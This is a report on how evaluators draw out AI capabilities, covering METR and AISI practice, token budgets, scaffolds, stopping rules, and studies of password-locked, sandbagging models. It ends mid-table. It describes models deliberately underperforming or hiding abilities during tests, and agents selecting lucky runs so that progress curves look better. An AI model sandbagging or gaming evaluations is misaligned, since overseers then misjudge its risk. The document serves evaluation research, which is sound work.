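The next step is to measure a baseline, which is the score before any special effort to raise it. METR wants even the baseline model to follow instructions reliably and to have a command line and some way of keeping track of a long task. If a new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at these basics, something is wrong with the setup. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since the company that hosts a model may run it with lower numerical precision or a shorter context window, and the average score alone may not reveal the problem.

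The evaluator then reads transcripts, the records of what the model did, especially in failed runs, because a pass rate doesn't show why runs failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's practice, lists software bugs and under-elicitation among the things a pass rate can hide. METR (2026) found such a bug when it tested two commercial coding scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

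METR's guidelines call a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off half the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model repeatedly misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but telling it to hurry will cause more mistakes on other tasks.

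Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgement. METR treats a failure as likely to be spurious mainly if an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it. Spurious failures also tend to go in the same direction each time. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they look has a bad habit, while one that errs both ways may be poor at judging difficulty.

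Evaluators should fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final run. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the agent and let it continue, or count the run as a success. This last option is generous because it credits the model with work it didn't finish. Evaluators should make a good-faith attempt to reduce real failures during tuning, then accept any that remain in the final run. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. METR acknowledges in *Resources* that misclassified failures can push the estimate up or down, and that correcting them may take a lot of work.

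Tuning repeats this cycle on the second group of items. The Network asks evaluators to record every change, why they made it and what effect it had, so that outsiders can judge whether the final test was fair. AISI also asks its researchers to report changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't try them again.

For the final run, the evaluator applies the best settings from tuning to the untouched items, preferably several times each. Models often give different results on identical runs, even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from word choice. METR wants someone to read every final run that fell short and write down why. A third party can then check whether the rules allow each remaining failure.

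### What evaluators can change

The methods differ in what they alter and in what they cost.

| Method | What changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions, examples or opening words | Staff time; a good prompt may suit only one model |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works before it answers | More tokens and longer waits |
| Tools | What the model can use, such as a command line or a browser | A secure test environment; the model may look up the answers |
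| Scaffold | How software manages memory, planning and repeated steps | Engineering time; gains may not carry over to other models |
| Repeated sampling | How many answers the model produces | Spending rises with each attempt; someone must recognise the right answer |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Training data, and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service |
| A version trained not to refuse | Willingness to attempt harmful tasks | The developer must supply it, or the tester must train one |

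The Network says that higher reasoning effort generally helps, most noticeably in subjects such as advanced mathematics, but more isn't always better. AISI researchers recently set a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per step because scores on one hard exam reportedly peak there.

Model versions trained not to refuse, often called helpful-only models, matter mainly for risk thresholds. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside evaluators at least a helpful-only version with the filters off. The gain from using one depends on how often the ordinary version refuses, so a general figure would mean little. METR's guidelines treat refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove them.

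Fine-tuning can do much more than remove refusals. It is harder to interpret because it may teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already has.

### Two abilities found late

Changing the prompt is the simplest of these methods, and it has produced two of the best-known surprising results. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the phrase "Let's think step by step" to questions for one of OpenAI's models. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. Other researchers had already obtained large gains by showing models worked examples, but this method needed none.

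Late in 2023, an independent tester hid an out-of-place sentence in a very long document and asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 about it. The model usually failed to use the sentence, which looked like a failure of memory. Anthropic then started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the model's score rose from 27% to 98%. Anthropic's explanation was that the model could already find the sentence but tended not to base an answer on a single remark that didn't fit its surroundings.

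Neither prompt contained any part of an answer, but the two cases differ in other ways. Step-by-step reasoning changes how the model reaches its answer and helps with many kinds of problem. Claude's failure was closer to a refusal, and the prompt that fixed it suits one narrow task. A developer who used the same opening everywhere might find the model relying on stray sentences it should ignore, so METR would probably class the original failure as a tradeoff.

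### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise from 27% to 98% on one test is hard to compare with a rise from 10% to 41% on another. Davidson and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by converting gains into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method. Let $f(C)$ be the score of an ordinary model trained with compute $C$, and $f_e(C)$ its score with the method added. The compute-equivalent gain $g$ is the number that satisfies

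$$f(gC) = f_e(C)$$

In a hypothetical example, better prompts raise a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with eight times the compute scores 55% on plain prompts. The gain from better prompts is then equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute.

Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* summarizes work by Davidson and colleagues, who considered five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study scaffolds, cite the work as finding that some techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute by 10 to 100 times. One agent scaffold, LATS, was equivalent to an increase of about ten times.

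These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another, and the gains of two methods can't safely be multiplied together, since both may fix the same failures. The unit can't measure a method that no amount of extra training could replace. For example, a larger model without web access still won't know today's news. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict later gains in this unit, but warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork.

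### Post-training and scaffolds

METR (2024) measured some gains directly, using 195 tasks in programming, system administration, question answering and similar areas. An agent that combined a simple scaffold with the raw version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, succeeded 5% of the time. The same scaffold reached 30% with the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further. That improvement was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

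METR then tried to do better itself by changing the prompts, adding tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and having the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The comparison is a little unfair to METR's own efforts. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompts might have raised the 5%. It also had no access to the weights and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, so someone with full access might have scored well above 38%. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer who tests for a dangerous ability before any post-training may badly underestimate it, and that once a competent team has trained the model to act as an agent, changing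 the software around it adds much less.

METR's test of commercial scaffolds in February 2026 gave a similar result. Many people suspected that METR was underrating models by using its own general-purpose software instead of Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed for their own models. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a basic loop of actions and results, and GPT-5 in both Codex and a scaffold that proposes and rates several actions before each step. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code outperformed the basic loop in 50.7% of samples, and Codex outperformed the other scaffold in 14.5%.

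One reason may be that people usually use these products interactively and check their work. When GPT-5 ran in Codex with no user present, it often finished by offering further help.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion after analyzing public Holistic Agent Leaderboard results for 18 models, each tested with more than one scaffold. Scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. But on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, the same change of scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'.

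The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues measured every gain against one general scaffold, and they accept that some of the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. They also had Claude Opus analyze the data and review the analysis under their guidance. METR, by contrast, started from simple scaffolds that already worked well. In its 2024 experiment, two popular open-source alternatives did noticeably worse than its most basic scaffold. Most likely, a bad scaffold can lower scores a lot, as with the one that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, but replacing a sound scaffold with a more elaborate one often raises them only a little.

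### Larger budgets

The clearest gains of 2026 come from letting models work for longer. In March, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which it and a second evaluator, Irregular, reran some of their private security tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

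Runs at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500, much less than the few million dollars METR had in mind for a full evaluation in 2024.

In June, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing security results. Budgets in the new tests ran from 5 million to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual amounts. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The researchers told it whether each answer was right in half the attempts, and only that they had saved the answer in the other half.

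Scores on several of the tests kept rising well past the usual token budgets. AISI's summary of the findings, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

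Some of the improvement also depends on telling the models whether they were right. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Scores with feedback better indicate what a hacker could do, while scores without it suit a user who can't check the answers.

For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had earlier found that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an evaluator with a small budget could be a year behind without knowing it. The measured trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

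A fixed token budget understates an agent's capability most on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

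When METR raised Opus 4.5's allowance in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. That doesn't contradict AISI's software results, since 8 million is already near the top of the range over which AISI reports the 25% gain. But it does mean that evaluators can't assume every extra million tokens will bring the same gain. McFadyen and colleagues found that more independent attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where each question stands alone, and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment such as a codebase.

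### Has reinforcement learning narrowed the gap?

Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so a phrase like "Let's think step by step" probably adds little. Some researchers think reinforcement learning has already taught models most of the habits that evaluators once had to elicit by hand. They therefore expect the elicitation gap to be small now for the kinds of task that developers train on, at budgets like those used in training.

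METR's two experiments fit this claim fairly well. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved results far more than METR's later work on prompts and scaffolds. By 2026, even specialist coding scaffolds gave no clear advantage on software tasks, which developers train their models for heavily.

However, AISI's largest gains came from token budgets far above the usual ones, and newer models, which had more training, gained more from extra tokens. Agents also don't seem to have learned from training to use all the time they have. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Under METR's guidelines, giving up early would count as a spurious failure, and reminding the agent of its remaining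 budget might prevent it.

The argument is also weak for tasks that are hard to train on. A developer can easily train a model on programming problems because software checks the answers, but it has no comparable way to reward good advice on growing a virus or running a business for a year. Defenders of the argument respond by assuming that the model could do as well on these messier tasks as it does on the ones it trained for, and they treat that as a cautious upper limit. This is sensible if the tasks are similar in difficulty, but nobody has a good method for deciding which programming task is as hard as a given laboratory problem.

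For software work at ordinary budgets, the evidence favours the argument. It is much less reassuring about dangerous abilities, where the attacker chooses the budget and developers may deliberately avoid training for those abilities.

### Reading a curve of score against effort

AISI recommends that evaluators plot scores against the number of tokens instead of reporting a single number. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound. In AISI's March results, success rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If this model also improved at a constant rate, each doubling would add about 5.4 points, and a score of 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. This projection is only a rough guide, because the gains must slow at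 some point before the score reaches 100%.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model may stop improving because of a limit on turns, a time limit, lost context or a lack of chances to revise its answer. Sometimes the flattening is noise. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, joelbkr recalls that everyone expected the models to level off, and the curve did seem to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data it kept rising.

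A curve also shows the effect of only the kind of effort on its horizontal axis. Even if a model does no better with ten times the tokens, a better prompt or an hour of fine-tuning might still make a large difference.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing these curves with human ones. People and agents each get the same budget to improve something, and the "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which people catch up with the agent. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% increase in speed. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so even the best agent outperformed people only on budgets below about $3,000. The $2,500 estimate is shaky because it rests largely on interviews with two contributors.

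### When to stop

The search could go on forever, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. Under METR's guidelines, they may stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the major types of remaining failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they only have to deal with the five most important of the remaining types. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

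In its accompanying evaluation protocol, METR frames the same idea as a question of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test. The word "predictably" limits what evaluators have to rule out. They have to rule out known methods that would probably work, but METR doesn't expect them to rule out the chance that a team trying 100 different strategies might find one that produces a large gain within a week. An evaluation that left out step-by-step prompting would have passed in 2021, when the method would have counted as an unforeseeable discovery, but would have clearly failed in 2023, when it was well known.

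This is the best of the rules because someone can check it afterwards by giving the model to a second team. The limit of five is more arbitrary, since a model with eight independent bad habits could still have three of them and satisfy the guidelines.

The budget needs its own rule, and METR's protocol recommends at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. That would be $6,000 for a 20-hour job at $150 an hour, whereas AISI's most expensive run in the March study cost $60. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether models keep solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

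Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra money mostly goes to runs that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose 20 attempts with a limit of $1 each cost $20 in total and yield one success. With a limit of $5 each, they cost $70 and yield ten successes, or $7 per success. With a limit of $20 each, they cost $200 and yield twelve, or about $17 per success. AISI presents the budget with the lowest cost per success as a way to get a good estimate of ability without overspending.

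That is reasonable for a business deciding what to spend, but it can mislead anyone checking a risk threshold. In the example, an evaluator who stops at $5 misses two successes. They cost an extra $130, or $65 each, which a criminal who expects to steal thousands would willingly pay. AISI itself advises evaluators to consider the skills, knowledge and computing resources of the people who might misuse the model when doing elicitation, and the stopping point should depend on these too.

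Evaluators also have to decide when they have enough data. Under METR's protocol, a developer that wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold repeats the whole set of tasks until the 95% confidence interval, corrected for checking the results several times, lies below the threshold. Otherwise the developer treats the model as above it. Repeating the tasks reduces the uncertainty from chance variation between runs, but if the prompt is poor, it only gives a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

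Even after elicitation stops, AISI advises testing a model again when outsiders release new agent software or find new ways to draw out its abilities.

### Scores inflated by tuning

A long search can also make a model look better than it is if evaluators tune on the items used for the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

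Choosing the best of many prompts can inflate a score even when no one cheats. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tests each one on 75 items. Each result has a standard error of about 5.8 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 61% on average. The evaluator reports 61% and believes the search for a better prompt has found one, but the chosen prompt would score about 50% on new items.

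METR saw something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun. Training times vary from run to run, and METR's curves recorded the best time each agent had reached so far, so they could only improve. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final code again, it was no faster than the starting code. The agents had just been picking out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did speed up the code, but by less than their curves suggested.

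A held-out set is the standard protection against overfitting, provided that evaluators use it only once. If they see the score, tune the agent further and run the held-out tasks again, those tasks have become part of the tuning set. In its guidelines, METR treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the held-out tasks as a warning sign. In that case it suggests also testing a less heavily tuned agent, since too much tuning can lower the score on new tasks as well as raise it on old ones.

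Evaluators can bias a score in either direction by choosing which runs to exclude. METR worries that a developer facing a risk threshold will find reasons to discard high scores. Its guidelines say that excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures should not lower the total score. An evaluator who suspects that a success came from a faulty task may change the task and run it again only if the code clearly departs from the specification, or if people who retry the task find it significantly easier than before. To discard a high score as memorised, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution, and not just a surprisingly good performance.

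## What can elicitation miss?

An evaluator who follows METR's stopping rule ends the search when no known fix is likely to raise the score much. The model may still have abilities that the evaluator didn't find, either because no prompt the evaluator would think of brings them out or because of an ordinary problem such as a faulty tool.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

As before, let $C$ be the set of conditions that matter for a decision, and $s(c)$ the model's score under conditions $c$. An evaluator can try only a finite set $T$ of those conditions. Since everything in $T$ is also in $C$,

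$$\max_{c \in T} s(c) \le \max_{c \in C} s(c)$$

Trying another prompt can raise the left-hand side or leave it unchanged. The evaluator can be sure that the two sides are equal only after trying everything in $C$, which is impossible even for short prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ such strings.

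Even a random sample of prompts can miss an ability that few prompts bring out. If a share $q$ of all prompts would bring out the ability, then $n$ random prompts all fail with probability $(1-q)^n$. After 1,000 failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about 0.3%. Prompts that rare still matter if someone who finds one shares it.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. Even the lower bound is most secure for the tasks tested. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on similar questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. Outside the test, the model might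 also be free to try approaches the evaluators never considered.

A model can also learn from its prompt. If it falls slightly short on every skill a dangerous task requires, it may look safe in tests of those skills. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it could still reach the required level by learning from material it receives while working, possibly just a manual that a user pastes in.

### What an upper bound would need

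An evaluator has to add assumptions to get from "we couldn't get the model to do this" to "nobody could". Barnett and Thiergart discuss most of the assumptions in the table, and researchers can test some of them.

| Assumption | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| The test tasks are a good substitute for the real ones | Partly, by comparing scores with results in realistic settings |
| The evaluators search at least as well as any likely attacker | Partly, by giving the model to a second team |
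| The methods would bring out the ability if the model had it | Yes, on models that researchers know to have a hidden ability |
| Attackers won't have better access to the model than the evaluators had | Partly, by testing the developer's security |
| The evaluators have thought of every route to harm | No |
| Nobody will invent a much better method | Only by waiting |

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, especially if they have advantages such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Evaluators lose those advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too. Evaluators also can't easily tell whether they have matched a well-resourced state, since its abilities are classified. But a sophisticated attacker may have little reason to work hard at elicitation if the model is no better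 than its own staff and can't automate their work at scale.

How strongly a negative result suggests that an ability is absent depends on the test's chance of missing that ability, the $m$ of the earlier calculation. According to Barnett and Thiergart, an evaluation that fails to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. That is fair when nobody has checked the evaluation's methods, but researchers have begun to measure $m$ for some methods.

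### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

If fine-tuning always drew out at least as much capability as the best prompt, evaluators could treat a model's score after fine-tuning as an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with prompts. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced with eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They tried five kinds of prompt-based attack on each version, and six kinds of change to its weights or internal activity.

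The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. After representation rerouting, one of the most successful unlearning methods, it scored 26%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The best prompts raised this to only 28%, so a tester who could change only the prompt would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Changing the model itself brought the score back to 66%. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, the most effective change raised the score to at least 57%. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates.

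Che and colleagues used two forms of fine-tuning, and the better of the two matched or beat the best prompts on 64 of the 65 versions. They then compared it with a prompt-based attack known only to the team members from AISI. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions, so a ceiling based on fine-tuning would have been too low for the other five (about 8%). This is a good record, but all the versions came from one small model, and other models might behave differently.

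The success of the 11 methods also tended to vary together, with three factors accounting for 89% of the variation. So if an evaluator tries 11 such methods and all of them fail, that is much weaker evidence than 11 independent failures.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method more directly by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it the method recovers. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and much worse when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. The recovery rate is

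$$R = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

For example, if a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 74% after elicitation, the recovery rate is 90%. The rate can exceed 100% if elicitation also improves the model in other ways.

#### Good examples and weak ones

Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. Fine-tuning on good examples restored nearly all the hidden performance on the first three. When the answer was a long text, a single example often recovered most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. The models still explained errors much less well than they did with the password, probably because they couldn't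 imitate the example explanations well.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their own hidden ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. A low score was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it might have seemed.

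They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs someone to grade answers but no examples of good ones. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors, as long as the locked model already gave some good answers to reward. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely succeeded. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of attempting the task, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability.

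#### Fine-tuning compared with other methods

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, usually by adding a fixed adjustment. They tested password-locked models and a harder kind designed to resist elicitation, using programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Activation steering failed, and they recommended fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on correct examples as the most widely adopted method.

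Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) argue in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that steering failed because of how researchers did it. Le et al. set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers properly, instead of adding an adjustment. The table gives average recovery rates.

| Models and task | Le and colleagues' edit | Fine-tuning |
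|---|---|---|
| 11 password-locked models, multiple choice | 94–101% | 90–103% |
| Two Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, multiple choice | 94% and 99% | – |
| A Gemma model from *The Elicitation Game*, multiple choice | 44% | – |
| Three models specialised in programming | 92–105% | – |
| One general model, programming | 39% | – |
| A harder model that Le and colleagues built, multiple choice | −11% | At most 19% |

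On the 11 password-locked models, adding random noise recovered no more than 3%.

To know which value to set in the edit, Le and colleagues needed a few examples of the model answering properly. They got these from the password-locked models by using the password, which an evaluator testing a real model wouldn't have. Without the password, the edit recovered only about 28% of the hidden ability.

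Fine-tuning's poor result on the harder model is hard to interpret. That model combined a password with representation rerouting, an unlearning method that Che and colleagues had largely reversed with a little fine-tuning. The difference may be due to the password or to how each team did its fine-tuning. Le and colleagues also tested the equivalent model from *The Elicitation Game*. Their edit seemed to recover 89% of the ability when they looked only at the choice of answer, but the model's writing had become incoherent, and recovery was 35% when they required coherent text.

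#### A test where the evaluators didn't know the answer

In these experiments the researchers knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave five models to a team of testers who didn't know which ones did. Another team had password-locked two of the five, both 70-billion-parameter models.

Prompting was unreliable, and one of the two locked models gained less from it than some ordinary models did. Fine-tuning on a single worked example of the task fully recovered the hidden ability in both models. The testers ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards.

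Training on a different task was less reliable. One model underperformed on many kinds of task, and an example from a science test raised its score on a security test by 17 percentage points. The other underperformed only on the security test, and examples from other tasks didn't help. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests helped neither, although it had worked in earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

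Fine-tuning on one example also raised the scores of ordinary models that weren't hiding anything, by about 10 points in two cases, so they had been under-elicited too. But some gains didn't come from existing abilities. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one example because their opponent always played the same way, and they could win by repeating the moves in the example.

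### How closely these models resemble ordinary ones

A password-locked model may be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the model to be good at the task before hiding the ability, so the ability was probably easier to recover than it would be in an ordinary model. The locking may also have been shallow. When they trained very small models to be locked from the start, instead of locking them afterwards, recovery took two to four times as many examples, though still few. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning might be harder to elicit than the models they studied.

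An ordinary model also has no single switch that restores its full performance. It might fail a long task because it misreads the instructions, gives up early and formats its answer badly, and one worked example may not correct all three problems. These experiments don't measure what a model could gain from new tools either, because the researchers hid only abilities that a prompt could already bring out.

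The failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than the successes. If random noise recovers almost nothing from a model known to have an ability, an evaluator shouldn't rely on noise to find an unknown one. A recovery rate near 100% shows that fine-tuning can work under favourable conditions, but evaluators still can't tell how often it would miss an ability in an ordinary model, because researchers know of few natural cases to check it against.

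### Ordinary causes of missed ability

Evaluators can miss an ability even when nobody has tried to hide it.

**Unwanted refusals.** Evaluators usually get around refusals by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but that version may do worse on other tasks. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, training models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero but also lowered scores on most other tasks. An evaluator should therefore test the ordinary version too and use the higher score. A model may also answer badly without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

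**Broken tools.** If a command line doesn't work properly, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Transcripts don't always make the cause obvious. The testers in Taylor and colleagues' exercise became suspicious of a model that kept repeating commands that had already failed, but it was an ordinary small model. A good model with a faulty tool might leave a similar record. Asking a person to complete a few of the tasks with the same tools would help show whether the tools were at fault.

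Elicitation can miss a capability when the token budget is too small. On AISI's simulated network attack, an evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more tokens.

**Badly served models.** A hosting provider may lower a model's numerical precision or shorten its context window without changing the model's name, so an evaluator may not notice. Comparing results with the developer's published scores helps only if the developer served the model properly.

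**Graders may not recognise a better answer.** Greenblatt and colleagues counted an explanation of a coding error as correct if it was close enough in meaning to a reference explanation. A model that found a different, genuine error could have been marked wrong. Human graders can make a similar mistake when a correct answer uses a method they don't understand.

Poor grading also affects elicitation, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't avoid the problem if the model is better than the people who write them. Barnett and Thiergart give the case of a model that could find new types of security flaw. It couldn't be fine-tuned on examples of those flaws, because nobody has discovered them yet.

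Several small faults can add up to a large error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could solve 80 of the 100 security tasks in the earlier example. It refuses 10% of those, a faulty tool ruins 10% of the remainder, it runs out of tokens on 15% of what is left, and the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers. Its expected score is

$$80 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 50$$

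The model is well above the risk threshold of 65, but the evaluator would report that it is well below it.

### Methods invented after release

Even an evaluation with none of these faults can become outdated. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test, CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in programs. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, built a new scaffold for the same model, which then exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

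The original testers could have allowed more attempts, but they couldn't have used a scaffold that didn't yet exist. They might have built something similar, but how much effort to expect of them is a separate question. Such large jumps may become rarer if newer models depend less on scaffolds, though Barnett and Thiergart consider this very uncertain.

When someone discovers a new elicitation method after a model has been tested, the consequences depend partly on who controls the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can test it again with the new method and restrict access if necessary. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can use the method, and the developer can't take the copies back.

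### Standing in for people and bounding the model itself

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to find the most a hostile person could achieve by using or modifying the model, so the testers stand in for that person. Generalisation-bounding elicitation is meant to find how dangerously the model itself might perform if something it encounters in use triggers behaviour that didn't appear in testing. Clymer notes that both use similar techniques, including prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

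A test that is adequate for human-bounding elicitation can still fail to show what a model could do on its own. If skilled testers search hard for a prompt that works and find none, less skilled outsiders who can also change only the prompt will probably fail too. But as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, might use abilities that the testers never brought out. It might also have deliberately underperformed during the test.

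A test can also understate the risk of misuse. Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model on a five-stage task until they are confident they have seen its best performance. The model reliably completes three stages but always fails the other two, so it never finishes the task. That result may be a good estimate of what the model could do alone, but a specialist who could handle those two stages could still complete the task with the model's help.

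In the exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, testers spent up to 160 person-hours on the models before they were allowed to train them, and their prompts drew little extra performance from one of the locked models. The performance they measured was probably a fair estimate of what outsiders with similar skill and time, and no password, could have obtained, but a poor estimate of what the model would do if someone's prompt contained the password. Fine-tuning on one worked example gave a much better estimate of the model's performance with the password.

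## When is a poor result a failure to try?

The password-locked models scored badly because researchers had trained them to, but when an ordinary model scores badly, the evaluator doesn't know why. The model may lack the ability, or the test may not have drawn it out. The model may also have openly declined the task, or held back while appearing to do its best. These explanations call for different responses.

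### Evidence for each explanation

| Explanation | What the evaluator sees | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
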